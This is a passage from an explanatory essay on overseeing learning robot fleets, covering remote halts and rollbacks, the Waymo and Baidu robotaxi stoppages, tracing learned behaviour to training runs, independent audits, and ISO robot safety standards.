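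Radio links sometimes fail, so a safe wireless stop can't depend on the stop message getting through. Usually, the transmitter sends a signal continuously, and the robot stops if it doesn't receive the signal for a short time. This means that every lost connection stops a robot. If each of 100 robots loses its signal once in 1,000 hours, the site will have a false stop about every 10 hours. Staff who get tired of restarting robots may be tempted to disable the system.

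Anyone in danger should be able to press the stop button, including visitors and cleaners. A false alarm interrupts work for a few minutes, but a worker who has to wait for a supervisor's permission may lose a finger. Only a trained person should restart the robot, after checking the area, releasing anyone who is trapped and confirming that the robot can safely continue. Operator B's staff could stop Robot B this way, but their button would not protect people at other sites whose robots have the same update.

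### Stopping a fleet

A manufacturer can respond at the level of the fleet in several ways, and the mildest may not be enough:

| Measure | What it does after the shelf accident | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Halt updates | Stops further robots from receiving the shorter reach | Every robot that already has it |
| Withdraw the version | Tells robots to stop using it, or switches off the shelf skill | Possibly no robot able to stack shelves |
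| Roll back | Restores the wide reach | Any fault that the old version also had |
| Halt remotely | Stops the robots altogether | Robots standing wherever they were, perhaps with a box in the air |

After the injury, halting updates should come first, because it has almost no downside and is easy to reverse. The manufacturer could then switch off the shelf skill until it had rolled the robots back. A remote halt makes sense if robots are moving dangerously and nobody knows which skill is causing it.

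How quickly a rollback works depends on where the policy runs. If it runs on cloud servers, as in AgiBot's 96-robot experiment, the company can load the old weights and change every robot's behaviour within seconds. If each robot stores its own weights, it has to download the old ones and switch at a safe moment, for instance after putting down a box. Each robot then needs to confirm to the company that the switch worked.

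Many devices refuse to install older software, so that attackers can't bring back a version with a known weakness. This protection could also stop a manufacturer from returning its robots to earlier weights. The manufacturer can avoid this by giving the old weights a new version number and signing them again, but it should test this before an emergency.

Offline robots won't receive these orders. If 5% of a fleet of 1,000 is offline, 50 robots keep the dangerous reach, and the manufacturer may have to telephone their owners. It could instead give each version a permit that expires after, say, 24 hours unless the robot renews it online. A robot without a valid permit would switch to a restricted mode with a few well-tested skills. This limits how long a withdrawn version can stay in use, but an internet failure lasting more than a day would also restrict robots that had nothing wrong with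 them. A longer permit makes sense where the robots do essential work, provided someone on site can still stop them.

An attacker who gained control of the remote halt could stop every customer's robots at once and demand money to restart them. The manufacturer can make this harder by having robots accept only signed commands and by requiring two employees to approve a halt of the whole fleet. The halt channel should carry only stop commands, so that nobody can use it to make a robot move. An attacker who has taken over a robot's main computer, as the Unitree flaw allowed, could also make the robot ignore a remote halt. The stop button on the robot therefore has to work without a network and through hardware separate from that computer.

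### Who can order a stop

In the shelf example, operator B can stop its own robot, but only the manufacturer can reach the robots in both warehouses. The model supplier is best placed to recognise that the new weights caused the accident. If the contracts don't specify who decides, the three companies might spend the first day discussing it. It would be sensible to let the manufacturer switch off a skill immediately after a serious injury, and let each operator stop its own robots without asking anyone. Legal duties of human oversight may affect how the companies divide this authority.

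Robthe failures can cause serious disruption when the people affected have no control over the machines, as happened in San Francisco. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of the city, and Waymo's cars began to block streets. Lightsource's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout* reports that the mayor, Daniel Lurie, said he phoned a Waymo chief executive to ask the company to remove the cars immediately. The city cannot regulate robotaxis because that authority belongs to the state, as one of its elected supervisors complained in The Voice of San Francisco.

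City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and in at least one case emergency staff waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. The authority to request a stop is of little use if nobody answers the phone, so a company with robots in public places needs a contact who can act within minutes and enough staff to answer when many people call about the same problem.

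### When every robot stops at once

The power cut also showed that stopping can be dangerous. Waymo's cars normally treat a junction with dark traffic lights as one where every driver must stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day. So many cars asked at once that a backlog formed, and some waited in the road for an answer.

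*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. The number of cars that stalled may be lower, since one car could stop several times. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, people had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 instances. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. The effect may have been larger, because the City and County of San Francisco told the state regulator that its own records couldn't show the full extent.

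Each request for help was reasonable by itself, but many cars asked for the same reason, so the requests no longer averaged out across the large fleet. If 600 cars each asked one question every five minutes and each answer took a minute, the company would need 120 people to keep up. Waymo had about 70 remote assistance workers on duty worldwide two months later.

Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) points out that some robotaxis also blocked others, so staff might have to free them in a particular order. A system that treats each car's request separately can't easily do that.

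Waymo paused its service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. It then gave the cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce the backlog in the next power cut, but partly by making the cars rely less on human confirmation. At the March 2026 hearing described by SFCTA, the company promised to triage urgent problems better. It declined to give its ratio of remote staff to cars or say when it would have enough people to respond faster.

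The Chinese company Baidu has had the same problem as Waymo. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 of its Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the roads of Wuhan. Police blamed a system failure, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reported that some passengers were stranded on an expressway and that there were minor collisions but no reported injuries. The suspected failure triggered the cars' safety stops. Stopping may have been the right response for a car with a fault, but it left people sitting in traffic. China then suspended new permits for driverless cars, and Baidu still hadn't explained the cause a month later, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). Some cities have since resumed issuing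 permits.

Waymo's problems in San Francisco continued after the power cut. Popa (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*, reported that cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic there over the Fourth of July holiday. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reported that cars stopped at flooded junctions in November, and that Waymo paused its service in the city until the weather improved. One car idled in the middle of a road and told its passenger to stay inside. Stopping before deep water is safer than being swept into a creek, but a stopped car still needs somewhere to wait.

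A remote halt could leave warehouse robots blocking a fire exit or holding heavy boxes over an aisle. A good one would let each robot put down its load and move out of the way before it stopped, unless continuing was more dangerous. The manufacturer would also need to plan how to get the robots working again. If 1,000 robots each needed 10 minutes of a technician's time, a team of 10 would take about 17 hours, not counting travel between sites.

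After the shelf accident, there would be little reason to stop the whole fleet, because the robots could carry on with other work while the shelf skill was switched off.

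## Tracing a behaviour to its source: records and audits

Switching off the shelf skill would protect other workers, but before training resumed, the model supplier would still have to identify which runs had taught the policy the shorter reach. An investigator would start with Robot B and work backwards through its policy version and the training run to Robot A. This would be possible only if somebody had kept records of these steps before the accident.

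### What an investigator would need

A provenance record shows which data, robots, training runs and approvals produced a given policy version. The investigator would need this as well as Robot B's own log. AgiBot didn't design its 96-robot experiment for accident investigations, but *Learning from Fleet Experience* shows how much of the information a learning fleet already produces:

| Record | What it could show in the shelf example | What AgiBot's system keeps |
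|---|---|---|
| Robot's sensor and action log | The arm crossed the gap because the policy told it to | A recording of each finished run |
| Policy version | Robot B was using the new weights | The version number, sent with every series of actions |
| Training run | When and how the model supplier trained those weights | Copies of the policy, saved at intervals |
| Runs that weighed most in training | Robot A's run, and any others like it | Priorities that change after failed runs, with no permanent copy described |
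| Robots and sites the runs came from | The first warehouse, where the aisle was empty | Identifiers that lead back to one robot |
| Labels and labellers | An employee of operator A marked the run as a success | The label, but no labeller's name that the paper mentions |
| Release approval | Who approved the update, and on what evidence | Nothing, since the procedure has no approval step |

When a robot requests its next actions from the cloud, the request identifies the workstation, the software process controlling the robot, the run and the step. The reply repeats these identifiers alongside the version tag. AgiBot needs the identifiers because a robot that has just restarted must reject an action computed for its previous situation. In an investigation, the identifiers and version tag could link Robot B's movement to the exact weights that produced it.

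Finding out what those weights had been trained on would be harder. Training draws on a rolling store of recent successful runs, which holds up to 350,000 frames for each of about 24 training processes. At roughly 3,500 frames per run, that is about 2,400 runs, or around two hours of the fleet's work. The system also writes runs to disk in groups of eight so training can resume after a crash. Keeping a day's recordings would take about 15 terabytes, so a company might well delete them. If it did, an investigator could learn that Robot A's run had mattered but be unable to watch it.

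A list of the data used in training would be far smaller. The planned 10,000 training steps draw about ten million short series of actions. If noting the run and moment each one came from takes eight bytes, the full list needs about 80 megabytes, a twentieth of the space for one recorded run. The paper doesn't describe such a list, but adding one would take little storage, even with the name of the person who labelled each run.

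The treatment of unfinished runs is more worrying. Each recording stays at the robot's site until an operator has labelled the run, and it is lost if the controlling software fails before then. Losing it hardly matters for training, but it matters for investigating accidents, which are a likely reason for a run to end early. If someone cut Robot B's power to free the worker's fingers, a system built this way could lose the only recording of the injury.

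### Why a complete record wouldn't show the cause

If the company had kept everything in the table, the investigator would know which 2,400 or so runs were in the store, but not which of them had changed the arm's path. Between one version and the next, training draws about half a million series of actions, and an average run supplies only one in 2,400 of them. Training on each run adjusts the same weights, so the effect of each run depends on the others.

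Robot A also made the shorter reach before the policy had trained on that run. Earlier training had made the movement possible, and training on Robot A's success then made it more likely. The investigator could reasonably say that the movement began to spread with Robot A, but it might have come from demonstrations by people who never saw the shelf.

Other robots might have found the same shortcut. Removing any one robot's run would then change very little, because the others would still teach the movement, but this would not mean that none of the runs mattered. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that such redundant examples make it harder to identify influential training data in language models.

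### Estimating what one run contributed

Training-data attribution aims to estimate how a policy would behave if a particular example had been missing from its training data, as *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) explains. The direct test is to retrain the policy without that example, but training involves chance, so a single comparison is weak evidence. To check 50 examples on a small language model, *LoRIF* (2026) used 50 different random starts. For each start, it trained one model on all the data and 50 models that each lacked one example, for a total of 2,550 training runs. At AgiBot's seven to eight hours per policy, that many runs would take more than two years if done one after another.

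Influence functions estimate the answer without retraining:

change in f without run z ≈ (1/n) · ∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(z)

Here f measures the behaviour being traced, such as the probability of the shorter reach, and n is the number of training examples. The term ∇ℓ(z) describes how training on run z changes the weights, and ∇f describes how sensitive the behaviour is to each weight. H measures how sharply the loss over all the training data rises as the weights move away from their trained values.

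For example, a policy might have a single weight, the distance at which the arm passes the gap. Training sets it to the average of 100 runs. If 99 of them pass at 30 centimetres and Robot A's passes at zero, the average is 29.7. Here ∇f and H are both 1 and ∇ℓ(z) is 29.7 − 0, so the formula gives an increase of 29.7 / 100 = 0.297 centimetres if Robot A's run is removed. The actual increase would be 0.3 centimetres.

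The estimate is this accurate because the example meets the method's assumptions. Large neural networks usually violate them, for instance because developers stop training before the weights have settled. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters. They trained some language models on a large body of text and others on the same text without the sentences that contained a particular fact or grammatical pattern. For questions that only the models trained on the full text answered correctly, they checked whether influence functions pointed to the removed sentences.

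For phrases such as "there are few cars", up to 86% of the ten sentences that the best method ranked as most influential had the right pattern. For words such as "himself", only 30% did, and for facts the best figure was 35%. A simple keyword search found the "himself" sentences every time, though it did worse than the best influence method on most other tests. Many of the wrongly chosen sentences were still related to the question, such as those that mentioned Paris but not France. These results could help an engineer improve a model, but they are weak evidence against a particular robot's owner. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that errors in tracing could lead to "unwarranted blame". Their models were small and processed only text, so the percentages may not apply to robots.

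Tracing a behaviour to its source is probably harder with robots because, as *CUPID* (2025) points out, training rewards a policy for matching recorded actions, whereas success depends on many actions in a row. *ATHENA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) made the calculation practical for π0, the policy that AgiBot started from, by reducing the graphics-processor time it needs from about 8,055 hours to 26. On six real tasks, a policy trained on the two-thirds of demonstrations that the method selected succeeded in 68% of trials, against 60% with all the demonstrations and 50% with a random two-thirds. Each policy had only 150 trials, so the gain over using all the data could be due to chance. More importantly, the experiment tested whether the scores help developers choose good training data, not whether they identify the run responsible for a particular movement.

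An investigator could also search the archive for recordings that resemble Robot B's reach. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026), researchers altered the task in 381 runs of π0.5, a later version of π0, and in 69% of them the policy followed a familiar behaviour from its demonstrations. A close match is therefore a sensible lead, but the paper presents its matches as observations, not proof of how the policy works.

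The best evidence would probably come from a smaller retraining test. The model supplier could return to the last version it saved before Robot A's run arrived and continue training twice, once with all the suspect runs and once without them. If only the policy trained with those runs reached across the gap, and repeating the test with different random starts gave the same result, the runs very likely caused the behaviour. Testing them as a group also helps because, if several runs are similar, removing just one might not change the behaviour. The test still wouldn't exactly recreate what would have happened without Robot A's run, because the other robots would have received different weights and recorded different runs.

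### Removing one robot's contribution

Operator A might leave the fleet after the accident and ask the model supplier to remove everything its robot contributed. The supplier can easily delete the recordings, but that doesn't change the weights of a model already trained on them.

The model supplier could go back to a version from before Robot A joined and retrain without Robot A's runs. But by then other robots may have used the shorter reach successfully, and the store holds those runs under those robots' identifiers. To remove Robot A's indirect contribution too, the supplier would have to exclude every run made with a version that had learned from Robot A, which could be almost all of the runs if Robot A joined early.

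Developers could instead use influence functions to estimate how much Robot A's data changed the weights, then reverse that change. Removing a whole robot's data is a larger change than removing one example. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) finds that the standard method is comparatively inaccurate in models with very many weights, and proposes a correction.

Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues published a more reliable method in 2021, but developers have to plan for it before training. They divide the training data into parts, train a separate model on each and combine the models' answers. To remove someone's data, they retrain only the model that used it. This works well for sorting images into categories, where models can vote. Robot policies are harder to combine, because the average of two good movements can be a bad one. Direct exchange between robots would make removal even harder.

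If relabelling the runs that enter the gap gets rid of the shorter reach, the company doesn't need to erase every trace of Robot A for safety reasons. Complete removal matters more when someone has withdrawn permission to use their data.

### What merging hides

Fleets that merge weights can keep video inside each building, but they lose much of the record of where a behaviour came from. The server could store the weights that each robot sent and later recalculate the average without Robot A's. In the earlier example, where Robot A's weight was 0.2 and Robot B's was 0.6, this would change the merged weight from 0.3 to 0.6. Testing both versions would show whether Robot A had introduced the shorter reach in that round of merging. The test wouldn't show which run was responsible, or that somebody had marked it as a success.

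Some systems hide even the robot's identity. In 2017 Google researchers published a method called secure aggregation, which lets a server calculate the sum of many devices' updates without seeing any individual update. This helps protect privacy, since other researchers have shown that a single update can reveal parts of the images used to compute it. But after an accident, nobody could tell from the server's records which robot had introduced the movement.

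As a reasonable compromise, each site could keep its own recordings for a few months, while the server keeps only an identifier and a digital fingerprint for each file. An investigator could then ask operator A for a particular recording and use the fingerprint to check that nobody had altered it. This fails if operator A has deleted the file, so the contract for joining the fleet should specify how long operators must keep their recordings.

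### Recorders on the robot

The roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed in 2017 that every robot should carry an "ethical black box", like an aircraft's flight recorder. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned this proposal into a draft standard. Data may flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't affect how the robot behaves. The recorder stores time-stamped records and overwrites the oldest when it runs out of space.

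The draft has fields for commands to the motors, the positions they reached, camera images, and the robot's decisions and the reasons for them, but nearly all of these are optional. A record of the robot's operation must contain its time and some technical details such as a checksum, so a recorder could comply and still be of little use. The draft also has no dedicated field for the version of a learned policy, although a manufacturer could add one. It is a first draft, published to invite comments.

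Logging reasons suits robots that follow explicit rules. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) describes how an investigator could read the sequence of steps by which a robot reached a wrong ethical decision. Robot B's policy doesn't produce reasons that could be logged, so a record of what engineers need to rerun the decision would be more useful: the camera images, the joint positions, the policy version and the random numbers it used. They could then change one thing at a time, for instance by restoring the old weights, and see whether the arm still crossed the gap.

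Recorders also differ in how much time they cover. According to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), an aircraft recorder typically covers 17 to 25 hours and a car's as little as 30 seconds. Either could capture Robot B's accident, but Robot A's run might have happened weeks earlier. An on-board recorder therefore cannot replace the model supplier's training records. EU machinery law sets minimum periods for keeping some records.

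Many cars have recorders that store data such as speed and braking around a crash, and the EU has required them in all new cars since July 2024. To protect drivers, EU rules forbid the recorders to store details that identify the individual car or its owner. A similar rule for learning fleets would make it impossible to trace behaviour between robots, because that requires a record of which robot supplied which run. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated driving in motorway lanes, is a closer model. It requires the car to record when the system switched on or off or prompted the driver to take over, and investigators must be able to identify the software version in use at the time.

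IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard from 2021, covers the transparency of autonomous systems more broadly. It sets out levels from 0 to 5 for several groups, including users, bystanders and accident investigators, because each needs different information. A worker beside Robot B might need a plain explanation of what it will do next, while an investigator needs detailed logs. The standard leaves others to decide which level a particular robot should reach. A warehouse could, for example, require a certain level for investigators before buying the robots.

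Investigators have to read logs alongside what people saw. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a staged accident in which a volunteer wore a robotic frame that supports the upper body. Other volunteers interviewed the witnesses and compared their accounts with the recorder's data to work out what had happened, why, and how to prevent it. In the shelf example, only interviews might reveal that operator B's staff reached through the gap all day, or that the labeller had looked at the box, not the arm.

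### Independent audits

An investigation starts after someone has been hurt. In 2021, Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues proposed in *Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits* that outsiders should regularly examine highly automated systems before anyone is hurt, much as accountants examine a company's finances. The 20 authors include a former chairman of the NTSB and an employee of the reinsurer Swiss Re. The auditors would review the company's risk assessment from before the system went into use, its records of the system in operation, and its compliance with local rules.

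The auditors would work from rules that a company either meets or doesn't. For the shelf robots, one rule might be that the model supplier can list every run used to train any version now in service. An auditor could pick ten versions at random and ask for the lists. Rules like this are easy to check, but a company could pass with perfect records of a dangerous policy. The audit therefore also has to examine whether the risk assessment considered people near the shelves.

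The authors expect insurers, courts and government agencies to enforce the audits. Insurers have a strong interest in them because they need to know who caused an accident. In the paper's example, a garage repairs a self-driving car's flat tyre and disturbs its sensors, which later causes a crash. The insurer would need a record of everyone who had worked on the car. In a learning fleet, that record would also have to include the people who supplied and labelled its training data. Stanford HAI's *Should Self-driving Cars and Care-bots all Come with Black Box Recorders?* (2021) notes that the authors don't call for government mandates. They do want companies to have to publish anonymised recorder data, including data on near misses, so others can learn from it.

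The weakest part of the proposal is how it would keep auditors independent. An accident could damage an auditor's reputation, and auditors might eventually need a licence that they could lose. But the paper acknowledges that they are not currently legally liable for misrepresenting a system's safety, and it doesn't settle who would choose and pay them. In financial auditing, the company being audited usually pays, and Enron's auditor approved its misleading accounts for years.

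There is good evidence that how auditors are paid affects how truthfully they report. Esther Duflo and colleagues studied pollution audits in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. Robot manufacturers in a sector could similarly pay into a fund that an oversight board uses to hire auditors. Falco and colleagues already propose national boards for each industry, though mainly to settle disputes about compliance.

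Company-run audits would be cheaper, but they have critics. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) says that companies' voluntary self-audits are often ignored. *Outsider Oversight* disputes the claim that corporate reporting on environmental and social responsibility is an encouraging model for auditing AI.

No robot company appears to have published the kind of audit proposed in 2021, which would cover both how a fleet behaves and how it learned that behaviour. Companies may have commissioned private audits, but the public and other manufacturers can't learn much from those.

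### Trade secrets and people on film

Manufacturers can reasonably object that provenance records would show competitors how they train their robots, since the choice of which runs to use may be among a company's most valuable knowledge. This is a good argument against publishing the records, but a much weaker one against showing them to an auditor who has promised confidentiality. Under the 2021 proposal, the auditor would see the details and protect the company's intellectual property. *Frontier AI auditing*, a later proposal for AI companies, also relies on secure access to non-public information. After an injury, a court might order a company to disclose records whether or not it had agreed to an audit.

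Secrecy is harder to reconcile with the call to publish accident data. A manufacturer could partly comply by describing the failure without disclosing the training method. A notice such as "The arm may enter openings beside shelves after the latest update" would give operator B the information it needed and competitors very little.

The people whom the robots film have a stronger objection. A household robot's cameras may record children, visitors and letters on a table, and warehouse staff may fear that their employer will use the recordings to time their breaks. Many of the people filmed never agreed to join a training programme. Removing names doesn't help much when faces and homes are visible. Blurring everyone could destroy the evidence, since the position of a hand might matter in the shelf example. Software could instead replace each person with a plain outline, which would keep the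 hand's position but hide whose it was.

A company could also limit who sees the recordings, for example by allowing access only after an injury or near miss and telling staff each time. EU data protection law generally lets people ask a company to delete video of them, but it makes an exception for data needed in legal claims, so a company could keep the recording of an accident while deleting routine footage.

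Much of the tracing doesn't need video. Each run's joint positions take up about 220 kilobytes, so the positions for all 9,834 runs in AgiBot's experiment would fit into roughly two gigabytes, compared with 15 terabytes for the full recordings. The joint positions and a plan of the shelf would show that Robot A's arm had crossed the gap, without showing anyone's face. They wouldn't show whether a hand was there, so after an injury the investigators would still need video or a witness.

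## What robot safety standards say about learned behaviour

Many of the rules an auditor checks a robot against come from technical standards. In these documents, experts from manufacturers, users, test laboratories and public authorities agree on requirements, such as how reliably a protective stop must work. National bodies approve most robot standards through ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, or its electrical counterpart, the IEC. Few of these standards mention learning. A safety engineer might say they don't need to, because they limit what a machine can do wherever its behaviour came from, including other robots.

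### When a standard binds

Standards are voluntary by themselves. But Carole Franklin, director of standards development at the American automation trade association A3, argues in ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* that the market makes companies follow them anyway, because companies have little choice once customers or regulators ask for certification. A standard can also become binding through a contract or a law that refers to it. In the EU, if the Commission lists a standard in the Official Journal, authorities presume that a manufacturer who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers.

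Several standards that matter for learning robots are still drafts and bind nobody. Experts first comment on a committee draft. National bodies then vote on a draft international standard, which needs support from at least 75% of those voting. They vote again on a final draft (ISO, 2026). ISO and the IEC sell the finished texts, so outsiders often have to judge a standard by its scope, its contents list and what committee members say about it.

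Machinery safety standards come in three types. ISO 12100, a type A standard, sets out how to assess and reduce risk for all machines. Type B standards cover one aspect of safety, such as emergency stops. Type C standards cover one kind of machine, such as industrial robots, and take precedence where they differ from type A or type B standards.

### From a hazard to a failure rate

Under ISO 12100, the designer of the shelf installation would first define its limits, including its intended use, the space it moves in and the people who might be nearby. The designer would then look for hazards and estimate how serious each one is. The best remedy is to remove the hazard by design, such as by building shelves without a gap. Guards and protective devices come next, and warnings come last.

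Some protective devices, such as a monitor that stops the arm before it reaches the gap, depend on the control system. ISO 13849-1 helps the designer decide how reliable each of these safety functions must be. The designer considers whether the injury would be slight or serious, how often people are exposed to the danger and whether they could avoid it. Operator B's staff reach through the gap all day and would have no time to pull back. If a crushed finger counts as serious, the monitor needs performance level e, the strictest of five. If it counts as slight, because broken fingers usually heal, level c is enough, which allows up to 30 times as many failures.

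Each level is a range of dangerous failures per hour, meaning failures that leave the function unable to protect anyone:

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | On average, one failure in | Equivalent SIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 hours | None |
| b | 0.000003 to 0.00001 | 100,000 to 330,000 hours | 1 |
| c | 0.000001 to 0.000003 | 330,000 to 1 million hours | 1 |
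| d | 0.0000001 to 0.000001 | 1 million to 10 million hours | 2 |
| e | Below 0.0000001 | More than 10 million hours | 3 |

Engineers calculate these figures rather than observing robots for millions of hours. The calculation uses how long parts such as relays and sensors usually last, how many faults the system detects by itself, and whether a second channel can take over. Engineers then validate the function, for example by disconnecting a sensor to check that the arm stops.

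The last column refers to the safety integrity levels of IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems in all industries. IEC 61508 distinguishes random failures, such as a worn relay, from systematic ones, such as a programming error that appears whenever the same conditions recur. Software has only systematic failures, so the standard prescribes a careful development process for it instead of a failure rate. Developers who later change safety software must analyse the effects and repeat the affected tests.

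This rule is close to what a learning fleet needs, but it covers only software that performs a safety function. Robot B's policy moved boxes and had no safety function, so the rule wouldn't have applied to its new weights.

### Why a neural network is hard to rate

Engineers could bring learning under these rules by making a neural network part of a safety function, for instance to recognise hands in a camera image. But a network's weights don't wear out as relays do. The network makes the same mistake whenever it receives the same input, and how often it receives such inputs depends on where the robot works. An error rate measured in one warehouse may not hold in another where the gloves or lighting are different.

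The required failure rates are also extremely low. Suppose a hand comes near the arm 20 times an hour. To reach level d, the network may miss no more than one hand in 20 million. A network that recognises 99.9% of hands would miss one about every 50 hours. To show with 95% confidence that a network meets the level d rate, engineers would need about 60 million test cases without a miss, all resembling the conditions in operator B's aisle.

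Adding a second channel helps less with neural networks than with relays. Two copies of the same network fail to detect the same hands, and two networks trained on the same images may share many of their mistakes. Inspecting the weights doesn't solve the problem either, because they contain no readable instructions.

Companies therefore usually keep the network out of the safety function and rely on a simple monitor, so the network needs no performance level. This is sensible engineering, but it exempts the part of the robot that learns from the strictest rules on testing and re-testing.

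### Industrial robots

ISO gives most of its robot safety standards the main title *Robotics*, so engineers refer to them by number. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots and has two parts, both revised in February 2025. Part 1 covers the robot itself, which it treats as an incomplete machine. It applies in workplaces that the public doesn't normally enter, including warehouses, so it would cover Robots A and B. If they had wheels, it would cover their arms but not the hazards of driving. Part 1 excludes service robots that the public can access, household products and medical robots.

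Part 1 also doesn't apply to robots built before the new edition appeared. A robot built in 2024 therefore isn't covered, even if it downloads a 2026 policy that makes it move quite differently.

The 2011 edition of Part 1 required only a few safety functions, and the new one requires more than 20, according to *Warning! Explicit Content* (2025) by Nelson Shea, who led the revision and works for the robot maker Universal Robots. The functions include monitoring the robot's speed and limiting its stopping distance. The standard also has requirements for limiting motion by software. Manufacturers used to have to build nearly all safety functions to level d, but now the level depends on the function, as Matthias Umbreit, a member of ISO's robotics committee, explains in IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*. By default, a protective stop needs level d and an emergency stop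 needs level c, though level b is usually enough for very weak robots.

None of the headings in Part 1 mentions learning or software updates. The closest headings cover cybersecurity, the settings of safety functions, and changing or adding component parts, and a relevant requirement could still appear under one of these. The definition of an industrial robot includes the means of programming it, "including any communications interface", so the connection that delivers new weights arguably counts as part of the robot.

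The new cybersecurity requirements would help against an attacker who tried to send Robot B poisoned weights. They wouldn't have stopped the shorter reach, because the update came from the manufacturer's own service and would have passed any check of its origin.

Part 2 covers robot installations, from design and commissioning to operation, maintenance and disposal (ISO, 2025). The company that installs a robot, called the integrator, has to assess the whole application, including the robot, its gripper, the boxes and the task program. Nelson Shea points out that an operator who buys the equipment and assembles it without help has the same duties. Whoever installs the robot must supply a handbook that explains its intended use and the limits of its motion.

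An operator could argue that a new policy replaces the task program and therefore changes the application that the integrator validated. The manufacturer could reply that a task program consists of instructions somebody wrote for a particular job, whereas the policy is part of the robot's general software. The definitions were clearer when an integrator programmed each movement on site.

Part 2 would still have given operator B's integrator good reason to deal with the gap. Robot standards distinguish the operating space, which the robot uses for its current task, from the larger restricted space, which its limits prevent it from leaving. The shorter reach changed only the operating space. If the integrator had protected people from everything within the restricted space, the update would have made no difference to their safety.

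Under ISO 13857, a general machinery standard, a dangerous movement behind an opening 4 to 12 centimetres wide must stay at least 85 centimetres away, because a person can put a whole arm through. The integrator could have closed the gap, limited the robot arm's movement or added a sensor that stopped it. Doing none of these would already have been a mistake at installation, and Robot B's usual wide swing merely hid it.

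Some robots work without fences because their force is low enough. For these, Part 2 includes limits from an earlier document, ISO/TS 15066, which allowed at most 140 newtons on a trapped hand or finger, about the weight of 14 kilograms. If Robot B had kept within this limit, the shorter reach would have been much less likely to break a bone. Part 2 also limits pressure, since a sharp edge can injure someone with much less force.

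Umbreit reports that the EU listed both parts in its Official Journal on 7 September 2026 under the old Machinery Directive. The American version, ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, follows the ISO text closely (Schirn, 2025, *What's New in the ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 Robot Safety Standard*). Nelson Shea expected ISO's 2011 edition to remain available until about spring 2027.

### Service and household robots

Integrators can fence off a factory robot, but a robot that serves drinks or helps someone out of bed has to work close to people, including children and untrained visitors. ISO 13482 covers such service robots in homes and workplaces. The published edition dates from 2014. Its replacement had reached the final draft by June 2026, according to ISO's *Robotics*.

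An earlier draft of the replacement, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), has a clause of little more than a page on "autonomous decisions and actions". Like most of the draft's clauses on hazards, it covers in turn safe design, protective measures, information for users, and testing. The 2014 edition also has a clause on this, which requires that a wrong decision not create an unacceptable risk. The manufacturer can meet this requirement by making the decision more reliable or by limiting the harm it could do.

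This clause comes closer to learned behaviour than anything in the headings of ISO 10218-1. A household robot that left a hot pan within a child's reach would have made a wrong decision. The clause would apply whether the robot learned to do so from another robot or from its programmers.

The draft also has a new clause on cybersecurity and data privacy, and it sets requirements for a single command device that controls several robots. It excludes toys, robots in road traffic, and robots that travel faster than 20 kilometres an hour. Another draft, IEC 63682, covers household robots and went out for comment in January 2026 (BSI, *BS EN IEC 63682 Robots for household and similar use*, 2026).

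American and Canadian manufacturers can use UL 3300, which covers robots that serve, inform, teach or entertain people. UL also publishes UL 5500, which covers remote updates to software that affects safety. Whether it applies to a policy update depends largely on how the manufacturer classifies the policy. If the manufacturer regards the policy as ordinary software because a separate monitor provides the protection, UL 5500 might not cover an update that changes where the robot puts hot pans.

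### Robots that drive or balance

ISO 3691-4, whose current edition dates from 2023, applies to driverless industrial trucks, which move pallets around factories and warehouses. The standard requires the trucks to have reliable equipment for detecting people. Installers must also assess the areas where the trucks will drive, including places too narrow for a person to step aside. A truck that learns a new route within an assessed area should still detect people. If it learns to use a narrow aisle that nobody assessed, its sensors may have too little room to work as intended.

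R15.08 is an American standard for industrial mobile robots, including those with an arm. Its first part, from 2020, is for manufacturers, and its second, from 2023, is for companies that install the robots at a site. An international equivalent, ISO 26058-1, is only a working draft, according to ISO's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots*. Another ISO group is drafting ISO 25874, *Robotics*, to collect requirements common to industrial and service robots. Requirements for learned behaviour and updates would fit well there, because the problem is much the same in a warehouse and a kitchen.

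No existing standard fully covers humanoids. According to a proposal for a new standard, published by the British standards body BSI, ISO 3691-4 excludes robots that balance actively, ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of mobility, and ISO 13482 doesn't cover industrial sites. A humanoid in a warehouse could therefore have an arm that meets ISO 10218 but legs that no published robot standard covers.

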